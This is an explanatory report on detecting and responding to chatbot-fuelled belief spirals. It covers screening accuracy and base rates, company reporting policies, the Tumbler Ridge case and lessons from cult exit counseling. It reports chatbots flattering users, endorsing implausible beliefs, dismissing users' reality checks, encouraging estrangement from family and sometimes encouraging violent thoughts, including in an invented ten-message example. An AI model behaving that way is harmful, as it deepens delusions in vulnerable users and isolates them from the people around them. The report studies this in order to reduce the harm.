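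Eleven of the Stanford histories have timestamps and span between 346 and 1,006 days. Researchers could use them to see whether night use or total use changed, or the range of subjects narrowed, before the first delusional messages or only afterward. Only changes that come beforehand could give an early warning. But 11 people are too few to settle the matter, and researchers would also need ordinary users' histories for comparison.

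### Language before people join a conspiracy forum

Klein, Clutton and Dunn (2019), in *Pathways to conspiracy*, looked for early signs in the writing of 15,370 Reddit users who later commented in r/conspiracy. They matched each one with a user who had first commented in the same forum within 24 hours of them but never joined r/conspiracy. A program counted how often each person used words from various categories before the future member's first comment in r/conspiracy. The two groups already differed in what they wrote and where they wrote it, which Klein and colleagues take as evidence that people select themselves into such communities.

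In *Among Us*, Corso, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who comment in r/conspiracy can be recognized by how they write about other subjects. They used more than 500 million comments from 22 large forums on subjects such as food, science and music. For each forum, they trained a program to distinguish users who had ever commented in r/conspiracy from an equal number who hadn't, based on 110 features of their language, including swearing, filler words and signs of anger. The program classified 87 percent of users correctly in the median forum, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The same method was only 60 percent accurate at identifying people who had commented in r/AskReddit, a general forum.

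Some of the results suggest that this may not work well for early detection. A single program for all 22 forums was right only 76 percent of the time, because the most useful features varied from forum to forum. Anger, for instance, stood out in hobby forums where most people were relaxed. A program trained on spirals about mathematics could similarly fail on spirals about romance or religion.

The other problem is that people's language barely changed as they got closer to joining. The program's accuracy rose by only 2.9 percentage points between the first and last periods before their first comment in r/conspiracy. It was mostly recognizing a type of person, and many people of that type never spiral. A detector built this way might flag suspicious or angry people for years and miss someone like Brooks, who had apparently shown no sign of such beliefs before. Corso and colleagues warn against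 using their method to profile individuals or justify removing what they write.

### What threat assessors look for

Threat assessors, who judge whether a particular person is likely to attack someone, pay more attention to what people do. One of their best-known instruments is the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, developed by the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy. It lists ten longer-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance, and eight warning behaviors that suggest a more immediate danger. Three of the warning behaviors could plausibly appear in a chat history:

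- **Fixation** is a growing preoccupation with a person or cause, along with a decline in the person's social life or work.
- **Identification** means that people come to see themselves as warriors or agents of a cause, or model themselves on earlier attackers.
- **Leakage** means telling a third party about an intention to harm someone.

Jaswant Singh Chail, the Windsor Castle intruder, showed at least two of these warning signs when he told Sarai that he was an assassin. His message could have served as a warning only if someone at the company or a program had been looking for it.

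TRAP-18 is of limited use for most belief spirals, which involve no plan to hurt anyone. But its idea of fixation is still useful, because it combines preoccupation with a decline in work and social life. A mathematician may think about one problem all day for years and be well. It is more worrying if the same person stops going to work and answering the phone. A chat history can reveal that decline only if the user mentions it, whereas a professional assessor can also interview relatives and colleagues. TRAP-18 is also meant for assessing people who have already come to someone's attention, not for searching the messages of millions of people.

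### Ten messages

The warning signs a program detects depend heavily on the level at which it analyzes a chat history, as an invented example shows. A man has been using a chatbot for about 20 minutes a day, mostly in the evening. In January he starts writing a novel with it. The table lists ten messages from the next three months and what a well-designed program might detect at each level.

| Message | Content | Single message | One conversation | Months |
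|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User, 8 January, 7:10 p.m. | Asks for help with a novel about a lighthouse keeper who receives coded signals | Nothing | Code introduced as fiction | Usual pattern of use |
| 2. Chatbot, a minute later | Calls the plot highly original | Praise, too common to matter | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3. User, 2 February, 9:30 p.m., same chat | Mentions that numbers on his electricity bill match the code in the novel | Nothing clear | Fictional code applied to real life | Nothing |
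| 4. Chatbot, a minute later | Replies that this can't be chance and that few people would have noticed | Special status; support for an implausible belief | First serious flag | Nothing |
| 5. User, 10:15 p.m. | Asks whether he is imagining things | Nothing; a sensible question | Reality check | Nothing |
| 6. Chatbot, a minute later | Assures him that he is thinking clearly and dismisses coincidence as an explanation | Rejected counterevidence | Failed reality check; flags recur | Nothing |
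| 7. User, 9 March, 2:40 a.m., new chat | Writes that he has stopped answering his sister's calls because she worries too much | Withdrawal from family | Nothing yet | Night use; new withdrawal |
| 8. Chatbot, a minute later | Suggests that she may not be ready to understand | Encourages distance from family | First flag in this chat | Same theme as in February |
| 9. User, 4 April, 3:20 a.m., new chat | Requests a polite letter to the energy regulator about irregular meter readings | Nothing; an ordinary complaint | Nothing | Four hours of use a day; plan to alert an authority |
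| 10. Chatbot, a minute later | Writes the letter, including the code | Nothing clear | Nothing | Code from the novel now treated as fact |

A program that checked only single messages would flag the chatbot's replies in February and March and the man's message about his sister. It would miss the letter, which is his first step outside the chat. A program that tracked each conversation separately would detect the fictional code entering real life and the failed reality check, but in March and April it would start again without the earlier history. Only a program that tracked the man for months could connect the letter with the novel.

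Even that program could be wrong. The man may be up at night with a new baby, have a long-standing quarrel with his sister, and be writing a novel whose next chapter is a letter to the regulator.

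## How often would detection be wrong, and what should follow a flag?

If a company screened all its users for belief spirals, its program would constantly flag people like the man with the lighthouse novel by mistake, because almost everyone it screened would be well. The number of these errors depends on the base rate, meaning how common a condition is among the people screened.

### A million users

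OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of users, or 700 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The estimate covers signs of illness rather than belief spirals, but nobody has a better figure. The table shows what happens if a detector catches 80 percent of these people and wrongly flags either 1 percent or 0.1 percent of everyone else.

| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
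|---|---|---|
| People with signs, flagged | 560 | 560 |
| People with signs, missed | 140 | 140 |
| Other people, wrongly flagged | 9,993 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 5% | 36% |

The last row comes from this formula, where b is the base rate, s is the share of real cases the detector catches and f is the share of other people it wrongly flags:

share of flags that are right = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

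Catching more cases barely raises the share of flags that are correct. If a detector found all 700 people but still flagged 1 percent of the rest, 6.5 percent of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector in the table could wrongly flag only about one person in 1,800.

With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the detector would flag about 8.4 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users every week. Spending five minutes checking each one would take about 17,600 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes OpenAI's review team as tiny and unable to keep up.

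If a company can afford reviewers, they make the remaining flags much more likely to be right. Suppose they confirm 90 percent of the correct flags in the first column and 5 percent of the wrong ones. They would pass on 504 people with signs and about 500 without, so about half of the remaining flags would be right. This assumes that the reviewers and the program make different mistakes, but a convincing piece of fiction might fool both.

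Planned violence is much rarer than psychosis, and Kunst and colleagues call violent extremism a "statistical tail event". If one user in a million were planning an attack, about one in every 1,250 flags from a detector with the lower false-alarm rate would be correct.

### Accuracy among people already harmed

Tests on people who have already been through a spiral make a detector look better than it would be in general use. The program that Mehta and colleagues used caught 80 percent of the users' messages that human raters considered delusional, but about a third of the messages it flagged were harmless. If its error rates hold across all 19 histories, it wrongly flagged roughly 6 percent of the harmless messages. Among users who write one delusional message in a thousand, about 1.4 percent of the messages it flagged would be delusional, because there would be far fewer delusional messages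 to find.

The true figure might be higher, because a request for a recipe is easier to judge than an ordinary message from someone in a spiral. It might also be lower, because 19 chat histories contain few of the sermons, thrillers and conspiracy jokes that a program would process elsewhere.

The study also cannot show how often a program would wrongly flag a person, as opposed to a message. All 19 users had been through a delusional episode, so flagging any of them would have been correct. Their episodes were also severe and presumably easier to recognize than a spiral in its first week, so a detector would probably miss more cases in general use.

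Mehta and colleagues warn that their program is not fit for diagnosing patients, deciding who needs care first, screening a population or automatically enforcing a company's rules.

### Who would be flagged by mistake?

One source of error is the definition of a delusion. Mehta and colleagues judge how implausible a belief is "relative to shared reality", but people differ in what they take to be real. A woman who writes that God told her to leave her job may be saying something her church would find ordinary. The researchers list religious and culturally grounded statements among those most at risk of misclassification, along with figurative, fictional and joking ones. They add that errors may disproportionately affect groups that had little part in labeling the examples.

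Novelists and role-players may spend months writing late at night, in the first person, about being hunted. Researchers and journalists paste other people's delusions into chatbots to study them. Moore and colleagues sent all 19 of the chat histories they were studying through Google's Gemini, and a program that judged their account by its content would have flagged it as an extremely severe spiral.

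The hardest people to classify are those whose unlikely belief is true. Psychologists call mistaking such a belief for a delusion the Martha Mitchell effect, after the wife of President Nixon's attorney general. Many people dismissed her claims about illegal acts in the White House as delusions before the Watergate scandal confirmed them. The chat history alone is often not enough to tell a true belief from a false one. A woman who really has a stalker may write much the same messages as one who only believes she does, and a mathematician with a real proof may sound as excited as Allan Brooks did.

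### What each response costs when the flag is wrong

A wrong flag does no harm until someone acts on it, and the possible actions differ enormously in what they cost the person.

| Response | Cost to a wrongly flagged person | How the person can put it right |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious replies | A less useful chatbot | Explain, or ignore it |
| Suggested break | A brief interruption | Ignore it |
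| Human review | A stranger reads private conversations | Usually impossible, since the person may never know |
| Alert to a chosen contact | A relative's alarm and some loss of privacy | Explain, though the relative may go on worrying |
| Account suspension | Access to work, old chats and perhaps a companion | Appeal to the company |
| Report to police | Possibly arrest, a lost job and a lasting record | Slowly, through lawyers and courts |

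At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the detector wrongly flags about 18 people for each person it identifies correctly. A response is worthwhile only if it helps that one person more than it harms the other 18. A suggested break could pass this test because it does so little harm to people who are wrongly flagged. A suspension almost certainly fails, and a report to the police would be indefensible without much stronger evidence. At a 0.1 percent rate, there are fewer than two wrong flags for each correct one, which might justify human review but would hardly justify a suspension without that review.

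Some responses can do harm even when the flag is right. During his spiral, Brooks was looking out for a black van. A notice that unknown staff had been reading his conversations would have confirmed what he feared. People who know a company may report them might also stop confiding in the chatbot. Jaswant Singh Chail wrote that he was lying to nearly everyone except Sarai. If he had held back from Sarai too, there would have been nothing to detect.

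Mehta and colleagues also warn that a company could use the same tools to find vulnerable users and keep them talking. They want any safety system to include human review, a way to contest decisions, and checks on whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others. They note that their statistical model needs only a yes-or-no label for each message. Once a program has assigned the labels, analysts could study how conversations escalate without reading the text, although this would not help with decisions about a particular person.

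### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI uses all six responses. At the mild end, ChatGPT can use "safety summaries", which are notes about signs of risk, to make its replies more careful. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI gave these notes an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some notes evidently contain errors, which could make ChatGPT more guarded with a novelist without his knowing why.

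ChatGPT may also suggest a break after long use. According to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, safety researchers at OpenAI had proposed this after a study of heavy users. Some colleagues considered the study too small and loosely designed, and the company adopted the idea only months later, after learning how badly some users had been affected. Weak evidence should have been enough, because a suggested break is only a small inconvenience to a wrongly flagged user.

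OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a new feature that lets an adult nominate another adult, who must accept, as a contact. If a program detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may alert this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but no part of the chat. Because the user agreed in advance and the message reveals little, a mistaken alert does less damage. But someone deep in a spiral may never have signed up, and can remove a contact who has begun to seem like part of a plot against them.

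OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) is the main document on threats to other people. Programs flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. Users can appeal a ban. OpenAI tells the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, and staff may conclude this even if the user hasn't named a target, a weapon and a time. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI added in October that ChatGPT would soon be able to end chats in which someone fixates on violence, and that the company might pause the account if this kept happening. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the announcement does not define the warning signs or give the number of accounts banned.

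These documents reserve alerts to a contact for self-harm and referrals to the police for threats to others. A spiral like Brooks's, about mathematics and encryption, would meet neither condition. He would probably get more careful replies and a suggestion to take a break, which is reasonable given how often a detector would be wrong about people like him. This also makes the quality of the chatbot's replies very important.

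Less is known about Anthropic's rules. Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) counts two police reports about Claude conversations within six weeks and finds no published threshold for either. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) draws on records of at least nine police reports about threats to the company's staff and offices. Five of the threats were in Claude conversations, and Anthropic gave the police information identifying the users even when its own security staff doubted that the threats were credible. A company has good reason to protect its employees, but a published threshold would matter even more when the company judging the evidence is also the possible victim.

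### What happens after a report to police

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not disclose how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of the year. The periods differ, but OpenAI now seems to contact the police at least as often as governments ask it for users' conversations.

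One report to police looks justified. A former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida had told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), she had kept screenshots of the threatening and harassing messages he sent her, so the police did not have to rely on the chats. He pleaded guilty in August to three felony charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

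The other case is less clear. OpenAI passed information to the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before a court released him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI supplied only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. An officer who read the Florida chats also saw only one side of the conversation.

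If a company reports a conversation, it should include the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots sometimes encouraged violent thoughts, and some beliefs began as fiction. Someone who reads only the user's messages can't tell whether the user proposed a plan, went along with one, or was writing a story with the chatbot.

### Tumbler Ridge

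On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a local school, and then herself. DW reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that she had described gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but decided that it did not meet the criteria for an imminent threat. The company contacted the Canadian police only after the attack.

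Detection therefore worked, and the failure, if there was one, was in the response. Two weeks after the attack, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would report the same account under its revised rules, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. Because the shooter had another account, the ban didn't necessarily stop her from using the chatbot. A suspension can do little to hinder a dangerous user, and it can be a serious loss for a harmless user who is flagged by mistake.

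It is harder to say whether the employees' decision was unreasonable at the time. This account stands out in hindsight, but they would have seen other people describing violence who never hurt anyone. To judge the threshold, we would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI banned that year and what became of their owners. The case also doesn't establish that the police would have prevented the attack.

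Victims, relatives and the province are now suing. In December, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the cases, arguing that it does not have the duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. If the count is right, refusals and good advice were not enough. So many refusals would also have been an obvious marker for a program to track. Outsiders may soon be able to check the count, because a judge has declined to keep the whole chat history sealed. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier refused to share it with the provincial government.

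None of these reports describes a belief spiral, so the case helps us understand what companies do with flags, but not how spirals end.

### What Prevent can teach

Under Britain's Prevent program, teachers, doctors and other public employees have had a legal duty since 2015 to help keep people from being drawn into terrorism. They refer anyone who seems to show early signs of extremism, officials assess each case, and a local panel called Channel offers voluntary support to those who seem to need it.

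In the year to March 2024, Channel took on 512 of 6,922 referrals, or 7 percent, according to Home Office statistics. Some of the other people referred received different help or declined the offer, so not all of those referrals were mistakes. Still, 7 percent is low given that the person making the referral usually knows the individual, an advantage that a program reading chats lacks.

Over-referral does harm even when nothing further happens. In 2021 the Guardian reported that a teacher had referred an 11-year-old boy for saying he would give "alms to the oppressed", which the teacher heard as "arms". In 2020 the High Court ruled that London's police had unlawfully kept records on another boy, also referred at 11, long after officers had closed his case. A company that flags users would also have to decide how long a mistaken flag stays on file and who can see it.

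In a 2017 study of the Prevent duty in English schools and colleges, Joel Busher and colleagues found widespread concern among staff that the duty made Muslim students feel stigmatized, but relatively little support for the claim that it had stopped open discussion in class. This suggests that monitoring could plausibly silence people but won't necessarily do so, though a classroom with a trusted teacher may be a poor guide to a private chat.

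A scheme that refers too many people can still miss a dangerous person. Between 2019 and 2021, Prevent received three referrals about Axel Rudakubana, a teenager preoccupied with violence. Officials closed the case each time, and in July 2024 he murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. A government review found that they had closed it too early and given too much weight to his lack of a clear ideology. Similarly, OpenAI's employees looked at the right account in June 2025 but did no more than ban it, because no attack seemed imminent.

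## How do exit counselors and deradicalization workers help people leave?

Relatives of cult members have been trying to help them leave since the early 1970s. The people who advise these relatives have learned, partly through lawsuits, to talk only with members who have agreed to talk. People who work with violent extremists use a similar approach, as do former chatbot users who now help others out of belief spirals.

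### From abduction to conversation

Ted Patrick, who handled community relations for Governor Ronald Reagan in California, coined the word "deprogramming" in 1971, after the Children of God tried to recruit his son and nephew. Deprogrammers believed that cults had taken away their members' ability to think for themselves, and that force was justified if it restored that ability. They sometimes seized people in the street, but more often they kept them in a house, cabin or motel room and argued with them for days.

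Between 1975 and 1977, American judges commonly gave parents temporary guardianship of adult children in such groups, which made it legal to detain them for deprogramming. *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* (Kent and Szimhart, 2002) describes how this legal protection disappeared. In 1977 a California appeals court overturned a lower court's guardianship orders, and judges elsewhere grew more cautious. In 1991 deprogrammers failed to change the mind of a young man, Jason Scott, who sued them with the help of a prominent Scientologist's law firm. The jury also held the Cult Awareness Network responsible because one of its contacts had given Scott's mother the deprogrammer's name. The verdict bankrupted the network and almost certainly ended the illegal deprogramming of adults in North America.

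Deprogramming had also failed more often than many parents realized. *Ethical Standards for Thought Reform Consultants* (Giambalvo, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) cites a 63 percent success rate from Michael Langone's survey of 94 parents. Of the 62 people in the survey whom deprogrammers had abducted, 23 went back to the group, although six of those later left. Failure could make matters worse, because many groups had taught their members to expect persecution and an abduction seemed to prove the group right.

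Force may have contributed little even when deprogramming worked. One researcher observed the five-day deprogramming of a Hare Krishna member and saw coercion only briefly, at the start. The rest was conversation, teaching and moral discussion, with surprisingly little confrontation. Exit counseling also relies on conversation, but participation is voluntary.

### An exit-counseling case from start to finish

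In 1993, Rick Larsen hired two exit counselors, Joseph Szimhart and Patrick Ryan, to talk to his wife, Helen. She had started calling herself Xanthe and moved over 2,000 miles away from her family under the influence of a small group called the Extra-Terrestrial Earth Mission. She left the group, and the couple later published a book that Kent and Szimhart call a rare firsthand account of the whole process. The book describes a successful case and was written partly by the client who paid for the counseling, but the stages it describes are typical.

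**Preparing the family.** A relative usually makes the first call. The counselor asks how the person has changed since joining, and should decline the case if there is no sign of harm. Giambalvo's *From Deprogramming to Thought Reform Consultation* gives the example of a family whose real objection is that their son plans to marry someone of another race. If the case goes ahead, the relatives spend two or three days with the counselors, learning what the group teaches and how to talk about it. The counselors observe how the relatives behave under pressure and who is unsuited to a major role in the intervention.

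**Gaining consent.** The family may openly ask the member to meet the counselors, or announce the meeting shortly before they arrive. Some counselors have pretended to meet the member by chance at a social event. Relatives are important at this stage because the member can end the conversation at any time. In a talk in CultNews' *Schenzhen International Symposium on Cultic Studies 2010* (2010), a practitioner explains that a member will stay out of respect for family and friends, but not for a stranger.

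The ethical standards require a counselor to stop immediately if anyone restrains the member. The member becomes the primary client once the intervention begins, even though the family arranged it. Counselors must also explain the purpose of the work at or before the start, which is hard to reconcile with a staged chance meeting. A counselor who stages one has a hidden plan, which is what Margaret Singer found most objectionable in cult recruiters.

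**Sharing information.** The counselors present the membership as a family problem and ask the member to help review information about the group. Over three or four days, they may go through internal documents, videos and press reports. A former member often joins them to answer questions about the leader and to show that people who leave can be well. Freedom of Mind's *Strategic Interaction Approach (SIA)*, exit counselor Steven Hassan's guide to his own method, advises dealing with any fear of leaving before discussing the leader or the doctrine.

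**Comparing it with experience.** Members are usually defensive at first. If the conversation goes well, they begin to ask questions and add their own examples, often of things they had noticed but couldn't discuss inside the group, such as deceptive fund-raising. In ODAN's *Exit Counseling from Opus Dei*, a former member of that Catholic organization recalls realizing that the counselor's questions kept going in circles and that the answers to them weren't good enough. The conversation shifted when the member agreed to read criticism by someone else who had left, and asked to take notes. Giambalvo writes that suddenly "snapping" out of it is rare.

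Some people who leave a group spend one to three weeks at a rehabilitation center, and Hassan expects recovery to take months or even years. Giambalvo thinks it may be unethical to intervene unless support is ready for afterward, since someone who leaves may lose their friends and purpose at the same time.

Exit counseling officially aims to help people make an informed choice, so counselors are supposed to respect a decision to stay. Nobody can make people leave a cult if they don't want to, according to a 2014 interview in ICSA Today, the magazine of the International Cultic Studies Association.

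Counselors disagree about how far to go beyond giving information. The ethical standards rule out hypnosis and other techniques that resemble those used by cults unless the client has given fully informed consent. Hassan objects that information-based counseling easily becomes an argument that one side has to lose. He trains relatives to build trust through ordinary calls, letters and visits, which he estimates takes about six months. He adds a three-day intervention only if it seems likely to succeed.

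### Does exit counseling work?

The evidence on how well these interventions work is poor. Kent and Szimhart concede that researchers have only vague ideas about what makes an intervention succeed, partly because counselors keep some of their methods secret from the groups. Hassan's guide claims an "excellent record" but argues that meaningful statistics are impossible because every case is unique. It also says that the few people who return to a group usually leave later, a claim that could let almost any outcome count as a success.

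Even a reliable success rate would be hard to interpret. Most of the recruits Eileen Barker studied left the Unification Church within two years without help, and Giambalvo says that thousands of people walk away from cults every year. A member who agrees to three days with a counselor may already be close to leaving. *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, a study of 50 current and former members, found that people who returned after deprogramming, people who left after it and people who left without it had belonged for different lengths of time. Without a comparison group, such differences could explain results that counselors credit to their own work.

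Exit counseling is also expensive and scarce. Kent and Szimhart estimated in 2002 that no more than half a dozen people in North America did it full-time, and that most charged under $1,000 a day. Even if belief spirals were rare, they would soon overwhelm a service of that size.

### Leaving violent groups

Exit programs for violent extremists grew out of research in Scandinavia. In the 1990s the Norwegian scholar Tore Bjørgo interviewed young people who had left neo-Nazi groups and sorted their reasons into push and pull factors. Push factors make membership unpleasant, such as quarrels, exhaustion or a feeling that the violence has gone too far. Pull factors are attractions outside the group, such as a partner, a career or a normal life.

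Norway started an exit program in 1997. Bernd Wagner, a former police detective, and Ingo Hasselbach, a former neo-Nazi leader, founded EXIT-Germany in 2000. People who want to leave must contact EXIT-Germany themselves. Its staff discuss the ideology with them and help with practical problems, such as finding work or dealing with threats from former comrades.

In the United States, Life After Hate does similar work with people from the violent far right. Its *Why we decline requests to speak with our clients* (2023) explains that clients sign informed consent for case management, peer mentoring or both. The mentors are "formers", people who once belonged to the movement, and the organization interviews them before they start. It doesn't call its clients formers, because they may be at any stage of leaving.

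Disengagement means stopping the behavior, while deradicalization means giving up the belief. A program can help someone leave a violent group, find a job and make new friends while they still hold many of the group's views. The job and friends then give the person a reason not to return, and the beliefs may weaken later.

In belief spirals, chatbot use and belief can also end separately, in either order. One of the former users whom Yang and colleagues interviewed gave up the belief but kept using chatbots for work. Allan Brooks has met people so deep in a delusion that they no longer need ChatGPT to sustain it. Taking the chatbot away from them would amount to disengagement, but their belief could continue.

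People often leave violent groups for reasons other than losing faith in the ideology. *Why They Leave* (Altier, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) studied 87 autobiographical accounts by people who had been involved in terrorism. Push factors appeared more often than pull factors as major reasons for leaving. The former members more often attributed their leaving to problems with the group's strategy, disputes with leaders or other members, unsatisfying daily tasks or burnout than to a change of belief.

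It is unclear how much exit programs add to this. EXIT-Germany has reported that only about 3 percent of its clients relapse, but they had all decided to seek help before they arrived. In a systematic review, *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2024) found no rigorous tests that could establish whether this kind of individual support works. A controlled trial would be difficult, because programs have few clients and can't easily refuse to help half of them. Terrorist violence is also so rare that most people would never commit it with or without a program.

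### Four people who stopped believing

Former conspiracy believers are a closer match for many chatbot users, because they had a belief and an online community but no organization that housed or employed them. For *'I think youtube's turning me into a flat earther'* (2025), Matthias, Benn and Harkin interviewed four of them in 2020. The researchers approached nine people, but two were suspicious and refused immediately, and three changed their minds.

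All four linked watching conspiracy videos to major life events, and some also described loneliness. One had lost several relatives and had a lot of spare time while off work. Membership then gave people friends and status. One said it was appealing to feel superior to people with PhDs, which sounds very much like Kruglanski's significance quest.

Former believers left for different reasons. One person's community asked them for professional help with a claim they knew from their own work was wrong. They had been able to accept a flat earth, but they felt it would be unethical to endorse this claim. Another person had a long conversation with an activist who asked believers what most convinced them that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, and offered to debunk it. That person then gave up one argument after another until they could no longer believe it.

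Ordinary debunking was less useful. One interviewee wouldn't have watched a debunking video while in the community because its members thought the people who made such videos were liars. Another complained that debunkers just laughed at flat-earthers. A third had seen a debate about September 11, but the speakers didn't address the points that seemed most convincing.

Other believers made leaving harder by harassing people who left and sometimes calling their employers. One person who quietly disappeared from a group turned on a tablet months later and found 128 missed calls and a lot of abuse. Some members left and came back, apparently because they were lonely or had been making money from the community.

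All four said they had never completely believed everything. Matthias and colleagues conclude that people who want to help should draw out existing doubts rather than try to plant new ones. The advice is sensible, but the accounts of four people who eventually left can't show that every believer has doubts. The researchers also acknowledge that the four may have remembered their past beliefs as closer to their present ones than they were, as people tend to do.

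Brooks is a better-documented example because he repeatedly asks for a reality check in the transcript. He already had doubts, so someone helping him would only have needed to give him a more reliable source than the chatbot to ask.

### The Human Line Project's support group

Brooks now moderates the Spiral Support Group, which the Human Line Project runs on Discord, an online chat service. Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old from Quebec, founded the project after a relative's spiral with ChatGPT ended in a court-ordered hospital stay. Harrison Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* reports that the group grew from four people to nearly 200 in 2025. The group doesn't claim to offer therapy.

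The group used to be easier to join. Several people in the middle of a crisis got in, posted long AI-generated texts about their beliefs and argued that these were true. Moderators now meet applicants by video first. New members then write an introduction about what happened to them, and soon see how similar the other introductions are. Some join meetings with their camera and microphone off and just listen. If someone goes back to the chatbot, the moderators contact them to tell them they can return.

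People who have been through a spiral and relatives of those who have also have separate channels. Someone who has just come out of a spiral may want to talk at length about what the chatbot's ideas meant to them, which can be very painful to read for someone whose marriage is ending over similar ideas. The two groups meet in a weekly call, where users hear what their families went through and relatives hear how good it felt to have a purpose. Members also make art together and share photos of meals and pets, so anyone who feels lonely has somewhere to go besides the chatbot.

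One member, Chad Nicholls, a software engineer and father of four, had spent six months trying to teach empathy to all language models with ChatGPT's help. At worst, he talked to it from 6 a.m. until 2 a.m. He then saw Brooks on CNN and recognized what ChatGPT had been telling him, including that he was uniquely qualified and had a duty to protect others. He wrote to Brooks, who brought him into the group.

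Nicholls had thought his mission was his alone, and another man's transcript was evidence that it wasn't. Sharing transcripts is probably the group's most useful adaptation of exit counseling. A former cult member can explain what the leader really did. Brooks couldn't refute Nicholls's theory that way, but he could show that ChatGPT had given very similar praise to a man with a completely different theory.

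The evidence that the group works comes from its own moderators and members. They say it has pulled several people back from a breakdown and succeeds most often with people who have already begun to doubt. The video screening also keeps out some of the people who are hardest to help. Brooks receives about as many emails from people who insist their discoveries are real as from people like Nicholls. Dex, a pseudonymous moderator, has helped strangers out of their spirals but hasn't found a way to get through to his wife.

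### Advice to relatives and friends

A relative can often start helping before the person is ready for a support group. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes how David offered to look at his friend Michael's programming project. The code didn't work, and Michael sent thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations to explain it. Michael was convinced he had found a flaw in humanity's understanding of physics. David thought it was like talking to a cult member, but there was no handbook for what to do next.

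Much of the advice to families of cult members still applies, and the first priority is to stay in contact. ICSA Today recommends giving the person "an atmosphere of emotional safety" and practical help such as a place to live. Hassan treats every text message and visit as a chance to build trust. Contact matters at least as much in a spiral, because without it the person may have only the chatbot to talk to.

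It also helps to learn what the person believes before arguing about it. In *Cult Involvement*, Langone (1985) suggests that parents gather valid information and set a constructive example. In a spiral, a relative could do both by asking to read part of the conversation with the chatbot and taking it seriously enough to ask questions. David asked how Michael could know that ChatGPT wasn't lying. The activist's question about the single most convincing point would also work here, because it directs the discussion to the evidence the person relies on.

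Ridicule is likely to fail with chatbot users for the same reason it failed with flat-earthers. Even a reasonable diagnosis can backfire if the person takes it to the chatbot, as Brooks did with his brother's suspicion of mania. A chatbot user with a phone can get a rebuttal within seconds, unlike a cult member in a cabin with two counselors, so relatives could ask the person to put the phone aside while they talk. Taking it by force would be closer to deprogramming, and *Wounded Faith* warns families that this may alienate the person they want to help.

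The advice about timing needs more changes. A counselor writing in ICSA Today (2015) offers families several options, including watchful waiting and setting a date to review the situation. Waiting may be reasonable when someone has belonged to a group for years. But Brooks's episode lasted about three weeks, so a review a month later would have come too late. If the person has stopped sleeping or talks of suicide, the family needs medical help rather than a counselor.

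### Without a leader or a group

Some of exit counseling's best tools have no direct equivalent in a belief spiral. Counselors collect documents about a group, but nobody has compiled any about a theory that one user recently invented with a chatbot. Hassan's method encourages idealistic members to notice when a group's policies contradict its own doctrine, but a chatbot's doctrine has no organization or leader behind it whose hypocrisy a user could notice.

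Many of the push factors that drive people out of extremist groups are missing too, though the pull factors remain:

| Reason for leaving | In an extremist group | Closest equivalent in a belief spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Push | Quarrels with leaders or members | Usually none, because the chatbot mostly agrees |
| Push | Burnout | Lost sleep and many hours a day in the chat |
| Push | Disappointment with what the group does | The chatbot makes a claim that is obviously false |
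| Pull | A partner, a job or a normal life | The same |

Contradictions in a chatbot's answers may help people leave a belief spiral in some of the ways that a group's hypocrisy helps members leave the group. Adele Lopez thought that a blatantly false claim by the chatbot was the most common reason people gave up their "awakened" chatbots. A relative can't count on the chatbot making such a claim, but could suggest asking a fresh session or a different model about the belief.

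Brooks got opposite answers from Gemini depending on how he worded the question. A fair check would therefore use a new conversation with memory turned off and describe the idea without saying whose it is. The answer would be harder to explain away if the person wrote the question and decided beforehand what answer would count against the belief.

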